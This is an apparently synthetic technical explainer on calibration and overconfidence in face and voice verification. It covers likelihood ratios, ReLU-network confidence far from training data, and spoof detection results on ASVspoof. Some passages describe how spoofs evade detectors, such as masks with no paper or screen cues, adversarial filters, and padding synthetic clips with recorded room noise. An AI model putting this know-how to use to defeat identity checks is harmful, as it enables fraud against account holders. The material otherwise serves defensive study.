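# Overconfident scores and calibration failure in biometric verification

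## Scores, thresholds and probabilities in a biometric check

Biometric verification is the automated check of a claimed identity against a person's body or behaviour, most often a face, fingerprint, iris or voice. The system compares a new sample with one that the claimed person gave at enrolment, and accepts or rejects the claim based on numbers called scores. People often take a high score to mean a high probability that the system is right. That is correct only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that the system is right in about 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 90%. Many biometric scores are not calibrated. The consequences are worst when a score is high and wrong, as when the system accepts a printed photo as a living face.

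### One login attempt

When a bank customer logs in with her face, her phone captures an image and two models process it. The comparator compares the new image with the enrolled one and returns a similarity score. The attack detector uses only the new image and returns a score for whether it shows a living person or a spoof, which is a sample made to pass as a living person's, such as a printed photo, a mask, a replayed recording or synthetic speech. The bank needs both models because the comparator measures only resemblance, so a sharp photo of the customer can also get a high similarity score. A sample captured from the living person who presents it is bona fide, even if that person lies about who she is.

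The comparator's first step is a neural network that turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in many face models) that serves as a point in a high-dimensional space. Developers usually train the network to name the person in each picture of a large labelled collection, as *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) describes, and then use the embeddings to compare people who were never in that collection. The second step measures the angle between two embeddings. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, the cosine similarity of two images is

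$$s(x_1,x_2)=\frac{f(x_1)^{\top}f(x_2)}{\|f(x_1)\|\,\|f(x_2)\|}$$

and it runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Speaker verifiers follow the same plan with voice recordings, though some replace the cosine with a statistical comparison of the two embeddings.

The attack detector instead ends with a layer that produces a raw number $z$, the logit, which a sigmoid function maps to the range between 0 and 1: $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 4.6 becomes 0.99. A detector with several classes (living face, print, screen, mask) uses the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each class's logit and divides by the sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. With two classes, the softmax is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. Papers often write the result as a probability. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation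 for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), for example, defines its bona fide score as $p(y=1\mid x)$, the probability that sample $x$ is bona fide. Training gives some reason to read the score as a probability for samples like those in the training set, but the sigmoid itself guarantees only that the score is in the right range for any input.

The bank then uses thresholds to decide how to act on the scores. In the simplest arrangement, it accepts the customer if her similarity score and her bona fide score each reach a fixed threshold. Engineers choose these thresholds using data set aside for the purpose. For the comparator, they commonly decide what rate of wrong acceptances they can tolerate and use the threshold that produces it.

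### The errors each model makes

The comparator makes genuine comparisons, between two samples from the same person, and impostor comparisons, between samples from different people. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons that the system accepts at a given threshold, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Researchers often summarize this trade-off with the equal error rate (EER), the value at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Finding that threshold requires knowing which test comparisons are genuine, so no one can set it in advance for a working system.

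The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the United States' standards institute, require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group and recommend an FNMR under 5%. The FMR figure concerns "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own face under another's name, and NIST warns that it does not cover active impersonation. The guidelines therefore require an attack detector for face recognition. They prohibit voice comparison, although much of the theory of calibrated scores was developed in speaker recognition.

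The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), gives the attack detector's errors their own names. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of spoofs that the detector classifies as bona fide samples. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide samples that it classifies as spoofs. Research papers often compute APCER over all attacks in a test set together, but the standard computes it separately for each "species" of attack, meaning each method of making spoofs. Its introduction explains why with an example in which testers present ten species of spoof, a hundred times each. One system detects 90% of the presentations but misses all of the tenth species, while another detects 85% of every species. The first system has the better pooled error rate,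 but an attacker who learns how to make the tenth species can get past it every time.

Testers can try a comparator on people who represent the system's users, so adding more people should hardly change its error rates. But nobody can test a spoof detector on a representative sample of all the spoofs attackers might invent, so ISO/IEC caution that an error rate measured on one set of attacks does not carry over to another. Their standard also defines a rate for the whole system, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is the share of spoofs of one species that get past both the comparator and the detector. NIST recommends keeping this rate below 7%, a limit 700 times the one it sets for zero-effort impostors.

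### Why a similarity of 0.8 is not an 80% chance

Suppose the customer's image scores 0.8 against her enrolled picture. The score is a cosine, which can be negative, so it is not an 80% probability. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 would not make it a probability either. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) traces the problem to the training objective, which trains the network to place pictures of the same person closer together than pictures of different people, regardless of how close they are in absolute terms. A network can meet this objective with impostor scores that cluster around 0.1 or around 0.6.

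Such scales can differ widely between text models, which compare sentences by the same cosine. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six common text encoders on a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ranked the pairs almost equally well, with rank correlations to the human ratings between 0.813 and 0.864. But pairs near a cosine of 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with one encoder and 0.189 with another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of the pairs, depending on the encoder. These figures do not carry over to faces, because they come from sentences and because human similarity ratings are not match probabilities. The mechanism still applies, since it depends only on training that fixes the order of scores but not their values.

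Brown and Russell find that even within a single face model, two pairs of faces with the same cosine similarity can have different chances of being a true match, depending on where in the embedding space they lie. Groups with few pictures in the training data tend to occupy sparser regions, where training constrained the embeddings less.

Even a perfect score can leave doubt about a person's identity. *Calibrated Confidence Scoring for Biometric Identification*, by Gorodnichy and Hoshino, illustrates this with a toy example from iris recognition, which compares strings of bits. Three enrolled people have strings of only six bits. A new scan of the same eye flips each bit with probability 1/3, while another person's string differs at each bit with probability 1/2. A scan arrives that agrees with the first person's string in all six bits and with each of the others in three. The first person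 is then eight times as likely to be the source as either of the others, so the correct confidence in this perfect match is only 80%. Real iris codes have 2,048 bits and leave far less doubt, but a conventional system would output the same "match" in both cases.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence, in what follows, means the probability that a system attaches, or that its users take it to attach, to its own decision. A detector that outputs a bona fide score of 0.97 accepts with confidence 0.97; one that outputs 0.03 rejects with the same confidence. Calibration is the agreement of such probabilities with observed frequencies. The standard illustration comes from weather forecasting, and *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) uses it too: if rain follows a 70% forecast on only 60% of occasions, the forecaster overestimates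 rain. For face verification, Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *FairCal*, put it as

$$P_{(x_1,x_2)\sim\mathcal{P}}(Y=1\mid \hat{C}=c)=c$$

where $Y=1$ means that the two images show the same person, $\hat{C}$ is the model's stated probability and $\mathcal{P}$ is the distribution from which the pairs come.

Discrimination is how well the scores separate the classes, regardless of their numerical values. A model can be well calibrated without discriminating, or discriminate well without being calibrated. Suppose 99% of a bank's login attempts are genuine, and a model outputs 0.99 for every attempt regardless of the image. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Now suppose another model ranks genuine pairs above impostor pairs, and its probabilities are cubed. Like any strictly increasing transformation, cubing preserves the ranking and the equal error rate, but the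 stated probabilities are now wrong. The error rates above cannot detect this miscalibration, which is why summary measures such as the expected calibration error and Cllr exist. Because the values can change without affecting the ranking, a function fitted after training can correct the scores while preserving their order.

### Likelihood ratios and the prior

A stated match probability mixes what the images show with how common impostors are. Speaker recognition keeps the two apart by means of the likelihood ratio. For a score $s$, it is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of that score in genuine comparisons, divided by its probability in impostor comparisons:

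$$\mathrm{LLR}=\log\frac{p(s\mid \text{same person})}{p(s\mid \text{different people})}$$

The logarithm makes it the log-likelihood ratio (LLR). Zero means that the evidence favours neither side. The prior $\pi$ is the probability of a genuine attempt before anyone has looked at the sample, and Bayes' rule combines the two by addition:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{same}\mid s)}{P(\text{different}\mid s)}=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\mathrm{LLR}$$

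Posterior log-odds equal prior log-odds plus the log-likelihood ratio (LLR). *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) bases its account of calibration on this rule. The examples below apply the rule in three settings to a likelihood ratio of 100, whose natural logarithm is 4.61.

| Share of attempts that are genuine | Prior log-odds | LLR | Posterior log-odds | Probability of a match |
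|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 4.61 | 9.20 | 0.9999 |
| 50% | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 1% | −4.60 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The images and the strength of the comparator's evidence are the same in every row, but an acceptance is wrong about once in 10,000 times in the first row and about half the time in the last. A wave of fraud can move a bank from the first row towards the last even if genuine customers' pictures stay the same. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier*, stress that the verifier cannot infer the prior $\pi$ from its input or learn it from a typical training set, so the user has to supply it. Given a calibrated likelihood ratio, the user then minimises errors by accepting whenever the ratio is at least $(1-\pi)/\pi$, which is about 0.01 in the first row and 99 in the last. If a false acceptance is ten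 times as harmful as a false rejection, both thresholds rise tenfold, and a ratio of 100 is no longer enough for acceptance in the last row.

Attack detectors rarely separate the evidence in a sample from the prior probability of an attack. Suppose half the training samples were spoofs, and the detector gives a new sample a 99% chance of being one. If that figure is calibrated for the training mix, the likelihood ratio is 99 in favour of a spoof. At a bank where one attempt in a thousand is a spoof, the same evidence implies only about a 9% chance that the sample is a spoof.

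A set of LLRs can also be overconfident. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer's test for this is that the LLR of the LLR must be the LLR. If a system reports a likelihood ratio of 100, then in a fresh set of labelled comparisons that value should occur 100 times as often among genuine comparisons as among impostor ones. The size of well-calibrated LLRs therefore depends on how well the system discriminates. When the LLRs follow bell curves (an idealisation, but a close one for their speaker system), the equal error rate determines the average LLR of a genuine comparison. By their formula, it is about 10.8 for a system with an EER of 1% and about 3.3 for one with an EER of 10%. So if the weaker system routinely reports LLRs of 10, it is overstating the strength of its evidence.

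### Calibrated for which population?

Calibration is defined with respect to a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{P}$, so a change in the population can destroy it even when the model stays the same. Brümmer and colleagues fitted a calibration function to a speaker verifier and tested it on three sets of recordings. On two of them, the error rate was near what theory predicts for a calibrated system. The third set consisted of very clean speech, on which the verifier separated speakers almost perfectly, with an EER of about 0.1%. But calibration on this set was so poor that the error rate of the verifier's decisions far exceeded what someone would get by ignoring the recordings and deciding from the prior alone.

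A single score cannot be calibrated on its own, because a login is either genuine or it isn't. Calibration compares scores with how often logins are genuine across a group of attempts, so the result depends on the group. A score of 0.9 may be accurate across all of a bank's logins but far too high for logins made at night from old phones.

### Unfamiliar inputs and borderline inputs

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the data used to train or calibrate the model. The difference matters here when it leaves the model with no basis for a judgement, as when a detector trained only on paper and screen attacks is shown a silicone mask. Other changes of source, such as a new camera, may make no difference. An input is borderline when the available evidence does not settle its class, so even an ideal model could not decide. For example, two small, blurred pictures might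 show the same man or two brothers, and training the comparator on more data would not settle which.

If half of all such blurred pairs show the same man, a probability of 0.5 is correct, and further training will not improve on it. For the mask, there is no recorded frequency for a probability to match, but labelled examples of such masks would supply one. Machine-learning researchers call the uncertainty in borderline cases like the blurred pair aleatoric, and the uncertainty in unfamiliar cases like the mask epistemic. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, for which a softmax can learn an intermediate probability. A softmax layer on its own does not lower its confidence for inputs far from the training data.

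Even when a system does give a middling score, the score doesn't show what caused it. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), networks trained on clear and ambiguous digits were also shown pictures of clothing. The softmax output was more spread out for a piece of clothing than for a digit only about 84% of the time, and the ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with the clothing. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) argues that a system free to reject inputs may not need to tell the two apart, since it should reject both. That is sound at the moment of login, but what the bank does next still depends on the cause. A second picture in better light may settle which of the blurred brothers is logging in, while a second picture of the mask will be as unfamiliar to the system as the first.

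## Why a trained classifier is confident about unfamiliar inputs

An attack detector can give a bona fide score of 0.99 to a kind of spoof that was not in its training data. Three general properties of classifiers contribute to this: the training loss favours extreme logits, the softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, and many networks extrapolate linearly beyond their training data. For a good spoof, the particular cues the detector learned probably matter more than any of these.

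### Why training makes logits grow

Developers usually train a classifier by minimising its cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the training samples, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. For an attack detector with logit $z$, the loss on a bona fide sample is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 4.6 gives $p=0.99$ and a loss of 0.01. The detector already classifies this sample correctly, but raising the logit to 9.2 would cut the loss to 0.0001. No finite logit brings the loss to zero, so once the detector classifies every training sample correctly, doubling its final-layer weights and bias lowers the loss without changing any decision.

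High confidence is accurate on the training samples, since the model gets nearly all of them right. But the same large weights produce the scores for new samples, on which the model makes more mistakes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed the effect on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. The average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Calibration was worse in deeper or wider networks and improved with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The paper did not claim to have proved the cause. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting the cross-entropy, so a developer who chose the model with the fewest errors would have picked one with worse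 probabilities.

Some later training methods counteract this growth. Label smoothing, for instance, replaces the target probability of 1 with a lower one. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this lowers the trained model's confidence. If the target is 0.9 in a two-class problem, the loss is lowest at a logit of 2.2, and larger logits increase it.

Newer image classifiers can be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photos in 1,000 classes. Three recent designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.038.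 Changing the source of the images raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, this worsened the older models' calibration but improved that of the recent models, because it offset their underconfidence.

Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, which could be the architecture, the training data or the training method. The underconfidence also may not occur in attack detectors. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned models on photos of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error rose with classification error in every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Attack detection is more similar to such medical tasks than to ImageNet, since it has few classes and comparatively little data.

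Results for models that answer questions about images are mixed too. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found open models overconfident on medical images in every condition it tested, and larger models were no better. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models in its June 2026 group were overconfident. The worst averaged 87.5% confidence with 58.3% accuracy. In the July group, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's confidence was 5.7 points below its accuracy. These figures use the confidence the models stated in their answers, so they do not show how cross-entropy affects a detector's logits.

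### Why a softmax cannot answer "neither"

The outputs of a softmax add up to 1, so any probability that one class loses goes to the others. These outputs depend only on the differences between the logits. With two classes, logits of −8 and −13 give the first class a probability of 0.993, as do logits of 13 and 8. A network might produce low logits for every class when an input resembles none of them, but the softmax discards that information.

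If a detector's classes are living face, print, screen and mask, and someone presents a wax head, none of the four is correct, but their probabilities still add up to 1. A detector with only two classes, bona fide and spoof, has a correct class for the wax head but no way to report that its training data did not cover such an object. The closest it can come is a score of 0.5, which gives both classes equal probability. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) treats equal probabilities for all classes as the right output for inputs unrelated to the task. However, 0.5 is also the right output for some borderline inputs, so the score is ambiguous.

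The comparator has a closed set of classes only during training. In use, it compares embeddings, so it does not have to divide probability among a list of identities.

A softmax classifier gives a high-confidence output only when its logits are far apart. A closed set of classes does not by itself separate them, since the softmax can still output 0.5 for a wax head.

### The theorem about inputs far from the data

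Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a large family of networks the logits do move apart as inputs get more extreme. These networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, and combining many ReLUs gives a function that is also made of straight pieces. The network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and in region $l$ it computes the logits as

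$$f(x)=V^l x+a^l$$

where $V^l$ is a fixed matrix with one row per class and $a^l$ is a fixed vector. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise affine.

Now take an input $x$, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outward from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and enter it again later. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each class's logit changes at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate takes the lead, and its margin over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The softmax turns this growing margin into a confidence that approaches 1:

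$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\;\max_k\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}}=1$$

The theorem applies to piecewise affine networks, which include those with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, and average or max pooling. No region's matrix may have two identical rows, because the gap between those two classes' logits would then not grow with the input. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, except those in which two classes tie exactly for the highest rate. Inputs must also be able to grow without limit.

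An example with a single input $x$ shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the training data lie between −1 and 2, and the model has learned the logit $2x-1$ for class A against class B.

| $x$ | Position | Logit | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | far outside the data | −21 | B | 0.9999999992 |
| −1 | edge of the data | −3 | B | 0.953 |
| 0.5 | decision boundary | 0 | tie | 0.5 |
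| 2 | edge of the data | 3 | A | 0.953 |
| 4 | outside the data | 7 | A | 0.9991 |
| 10 | far outside the data | 19 | A | 0.999999994 |

At $x=10$, the confidence is about 6 billionths below 1, although the model has no data beyond $x=2$. Dividing every logit by 2, as temperature scaling might do after training, still leaves a confidence of 0.9999. The prediction may be correct, if large values of $x$ do belong to class A. The theorem describes only the confidence, not how often the prediction is wrong.

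In this example, identical rows would make the model's function flat beyond $x=2$. The logit would stay at 3, so the confidence would never approach 1, but it would remain at 0.953 however far $x$ moved from the data.

### How far the theorem reaches

Pixel values have a fixed range, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so an image cannot be moved infinitely far from the training set and the theorem does not strictly apply. Hein and colleagues found that networks can still be highly confident about meaningless images within that range. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until an ordinarily trained network reached a confidence of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network that recognised handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photos. Many pixel values were then outside the permitted range. After the researchers forced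 these values back into the range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95% on each of the four datasets tested.

A model's limiting behaviour can matter directly in tasks without such a range. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) uses time as an input, and time can grow indefinitely. Its model reached its limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the data.

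Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as the GELU, and the proof does not automatically extend to them. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network outside its training data and found that its output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens towards zero on the other.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that a softmax confidence can approach 1 only if the gap between logits grows without limit. They point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size, keeps the logits bounded and so stops confidence from approaching 1. Batch normalisation, which uses averages from the training data, may not keep them bounded.

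Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a related result for infinitely wide networks trained to completion with a squared-error loss. A single layer normalisation anywhere in such a network bounds its expected output for every input, while networks without one can produce arbitrarily large outputs. The bound depends on how the network is trained, because they also show that the weights of some networks with layer normalisation can be chosen to fit the training data and still produce arbitrarily large outputs. Real attack detectors have finite width and usually a cross-entropy loss, so the theorem supports using layer normalisation but doesn't guarantee a bound for any particular detector. Even a bounded logit can give high confidence, since a limit of 10 allows a confidence of 0.99995.

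The argument does not carry over directly to a comparator that uses cosine similarity. If its network is piecewise affine, an image's embedding grows longer as the image moves outward, and its direction approaches that of $V^l x$ (unless this vector is zero). The cosine does not depend on length, so the embedding's cosine with a customer's enrolled embedding approaches some value between −1 and 1, which need not be close to 1. If engineers convert the cosine into a probability with a fixed logistic function, the logit is also bounded. The theorem's argument for extreme confidence therefore no longer applies, but two unfamiliar pictures of different people can still have embeddings that point in similar directions.

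### Training for low confidence far away

The most direct remedy is to include meaningless inputs in training and penalise confidence on them. Hein and colleagues add noise images $z$ to the training set and minimise

$$\text{cross-entropy on real samples}\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\max_k \log p_k(z)\right]$$

where $p_k(z)$ is the probability of class $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term is lowest when all classes have equal probability. In a stronger version, they first alter each noise image within a small range to make the network as confident as possible, and then apply the penalty to the altered image. The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 0.1.

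| Input | Ordinary training | Penalty on noise | Penalty on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Photos of house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Neither penalty increased the error on CIFAR-10. Both removed the confidence on plain noise, but only the stronger one also worked against the deliberate alterations. Neither made much difference for photos from CIFAR-100, which resemble the training images much more than noise does. The method also does not guarantee low confidence on distant inputs, because the network is still piecewise affine. Multiplying noise images by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, although the median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

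Another approach gives the classifier an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary extra class is not guaranteed to get the highest probability far from the training data, because its logit is linear like the others and may not grow the fastest. Rashid and colleagues therefore compute the extra logit from the squares of the numbers in the embedding, with positive weights, so that it eventually exceeds the linear logits. In the one-dimensional example, let the logits of A and B be $2x-1$ and 0, and let the extra class have the logit $0.5x^2-5$. At $x=2$, class A still has a probability of 0.95. At $x=10$, the extra logit is 45 and A's is 19, so class A's probability is about 5 in a trillion.

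Rashid and colleagues prove that, with this construction, confidence in an original class can never approach 1 as an input moves away from the training data. For ReLU networks that meet a condition like the one about identical rows, they also prove that the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction. These proofs do not cover moderate distances. In the example, class A's probability first rises to 0.989 at $x=3$, and the extra class becomes more probable only at about $x=5.5$. To recognise unfamiliar inputs closer to the data, the method relies on training with an additional set of unrelated images.

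A Bayesian last layer instead accounts for doubt about the weights. Ordinary training selects a single weight vector, even though others would fit the data almost as well. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace it with a bell-shaped distribution that has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and average the prediction over that distribution. If $\phi$ is the vector of features that enters the last layer, the averaged prediction is approximately $\sigma(z)$, with

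$$z=\frac{\mu^{\top}\phi}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}$$

As the features grow, the numerator and the denominator grow at the same rate, so $z$ approaches a constant instead of infinity. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the slope of 2 has a standard deviation of 1 and the intercept stays fixed at −1. The confidence then never exceeds about 0.96, however large $x$ becomes. But the confidence also falls from 0.95 to 0.87 at $x=2$, where the model has data. Doubling the standard deviation lowers the limit to 0.83 and the confidence at $x=2$ to 0.75. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a wider distribution reduces false confidence far from the training data but makes the model underconfident on familiar data.

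Their proof covers two-class networks, which suits an attack detector that separates bona fide samples from spoofs. It guarantees that confidence far from the training data approaches a limit below 1, but that limit need not be near 0.5. The averaged logit in their method always has the same sign as the original, so a spoof that the detector wrongly accepted at a threshold of 0.5 still passes, though a stricter threshold may now stop it. A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds a component whose variance grows faster with distance, so that the model becomes maximally uncertain far from the training data.

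Meinke and Hein offer the most explicit guarantee. They train two density models alongside the classifier, one for task images and one for a broad collection of other images. Where the second density is much higher than the first, their formula replaces the classifier's output with equal probabilities for all classes. Because the density models are mixtures of bell curves, one can calculate both a distance beyond which confidence must be close to its minimum and an upper limit on confidence for all images within a chosen range of a given image. They used these limits to find ranges around noise images where their own model's confidence was provably low, then searched those ranges for images that other methods would accept with high confidence. They found such images for every other method they tested, on at least one dataset each.

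### Confident errors close to the training data

All of these guarantees depend on distance, but a successful spoof is usually close to real samples because attackers try to make a mask or synthetic voice resemble a living person as closely as possible. The most plausible alternative explanation for confident errors on such samples is that the detector relies on cues specific to the attacks in its training set.

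Suppose a detector was trained on only two kinds of attack, printed photos and screens, and learned to check for paper texture and screen patterns. Its logit is $4-6p-6s$, where $p$ is 1 if the image shows paper texture and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is 1 if it shows a screen pattern and 0 otherwise. A living face has neither and gets a bona fide score of 0.98. A print or a screen gets 0.12. A silicone mask also has neither paper texture nor a screen pattern, so it gets 0.98 too. Because the mask is identical to a living face in the two features the detector uses, penalizing inputs that are far from the training data in those features would not lower its score.

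Cross-entropy training encourages such reliance because any feature that separates the training classes lowers the loss, whether or not it is related to spoofing. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The best-documented example in biometrics is silence in ASVspoof 2019, a widely used collection of genuine and synthetic speech in which the genuine recordings have longer silences at the beginning and end. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) recounts that a model using only the length of the opening silence performs well above chance on this collection. The content of the silence can also distinguish synthetic speech from genuine speech. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes synthesisers that output exact zeros in pauses, where a real recording contains faint room noise.

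A shortcut can produce very confident scores even after calibration. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) combines five small detectors, each examining a different kind of artefact. To demonstrate how a shortcut would show up, the researchers added a sixth that used only the duration of silence. It returned calibrated LLRs above 2 on one type of synthetic speech for which the other detectors had found little evidence. Such scores can be accurate within ASVspoof 2019, where silence does predict the class. But if an attacker added a second of recorded room noise to each end of a synthetic clip, the same detector would treat the long silence as evidence that the speech was genuine.

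Removing silence from recordings is one way to test how much a detector depends on it. The organisers of the ASVspoof 2021 challenge included hidden test sets with the non-speech parts cut out. The top-ranked systems did worse on these, and the drop was larger for speech synthesised from text than for converted recordings of real voices. Developers can also trim silence before training, so that the detector has to use the speech itself. But this removes only a cue that someone has already found, and the remaining task may be harder. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* reports that speech from end-to-end synthesisers, which turn text into sound with a single network, remained harder to detect without silence even after researchers retrained the detector.

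## What spoofed samples do to match scores and attack detectors

A good spoof can get a high score from both of the bank's models, the comparator and the attack detector. The comparator's high score for a sharp photo of the customer is correct because the photo does resemble her, but a bona fide score of 0.99 for a mask is an error by the attack detector.

### Why a good spoof should match

The likelihood ratio behind a match score compares only two explanations, that the samples come from the same person or from different people, and developers estimate it from bona fide samples. It leaves out a third possibility, that a sample is spoofed. A cloned voice that sounds just like a customer fits the same-person explanation well, even though the customer isn't speaking.

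Suppose 98% of attempts are genuine, 1% come from ordinary impostors and 1% are spoofs. A sample gets a score that is 1,000 times as common in genuine comparisons as in impostor ones. If a bank ignores spoofs, it will estimate the chance of a wrong acceptance at about 1 in 98,000. If spoofs get such scores as often as genuine customers do, the true chance is about 1 in 99. A better comparator that returned a ratio of a million would cut the bank's estimate to 1 in 98 million, but the true chance would stay at about 1 in 99 because it depends almost entirely on how common spoofs are. A calibration test that used only genuine and impostor comparisons would not expose the problem.

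The 2024 ASVspoof 5 challenge for detectors of synthetic speech measured how far spoofs mislead a real comparator. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers built the database from recordings of almost 2,000 people, each using their own equipment, whereas earlier editions had about 100 speakers in a studio. The organisers divided the source recordings into three parts. One group of contributors built speech synthesisers from the first part, and the organisers used the output to train trial comparators and detectors. A second group cloned voices from the second part, checked the clones against these trial models and used the results to tune their synthesisers. The tuned synthesisers then cloned voices from the third part for the challenge's development and evaluation sets.

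The evaluation set has 16 attacks. Seven also pass the speech through a filter designed to mislead the detector, the comparator or both. The organisers cut the silence from both ends of the evaluation recordings, which removed the best-known shortcut in the 2019 collection.

The organisers' comparator was a common type of speaker network with cosine scoring, trained on two large collections of ordinary speech. Its EER was 5% at separating genuine speakers from ordinary impostors, and much higher against the spoofs. If spoofs scored exactly like the real person, the EER would be 50%. The least effective attack used the voice-conversion system DiffVC, and adding a filter aimed at comparators made the attack more effective.

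Making the comparator stricter about signs of processing would be a poor remedy, because it also has to recognise customers over bad phone lines. Adding a separate detector helps only if it detects spoofing well. When the organisers combined their comparator with one of the challenge's baseline detectors, it performed about the same as with a detector that guessed at random.

### Speech detectors on unseen attacks

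An attack detector is designed to tell spoofed samples from genuine ones, but developers have to train it on particular attacks. ASVspoof 5 has eight attacks in its training set, eight others in its development set and 16 more in its evaluation set. All eight training attacks turn text into speech, while the evaluation set also includes systems that convert one person's voice into another's. The two baseline detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, had done well on earlier ASVspoof collections, but on ASVspoof 5 their equal error rates (EERs) were 36.0% and 29.1%. The organisers suggested that the stronger attacks and varied recording quality may both have contributed.

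Those figures are now out of date. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, a 2026 paper on a commercial detector, quotes leaderboard EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% for four other commercial detectors on the same evaluation data. However, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2025) had already announced the database's public release in a second paper titled *ASVspoof 5*. Developers have since been able to study the 16 attacks, so a low EER on them is weaker evidence that a detector will catch a new attack than it would have been in 2024.

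A pooled EER also hides large differences between attacks. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an EER of 3.60% over the whole evaluation set, but 0.48% on speech from XTTS and 7.74% on speech from YourTTS, although both are ready-made voice cloners and the development set contains another version of YourTTS. EERs varied less across audio compression methods, from 2.88% to 4.48%.

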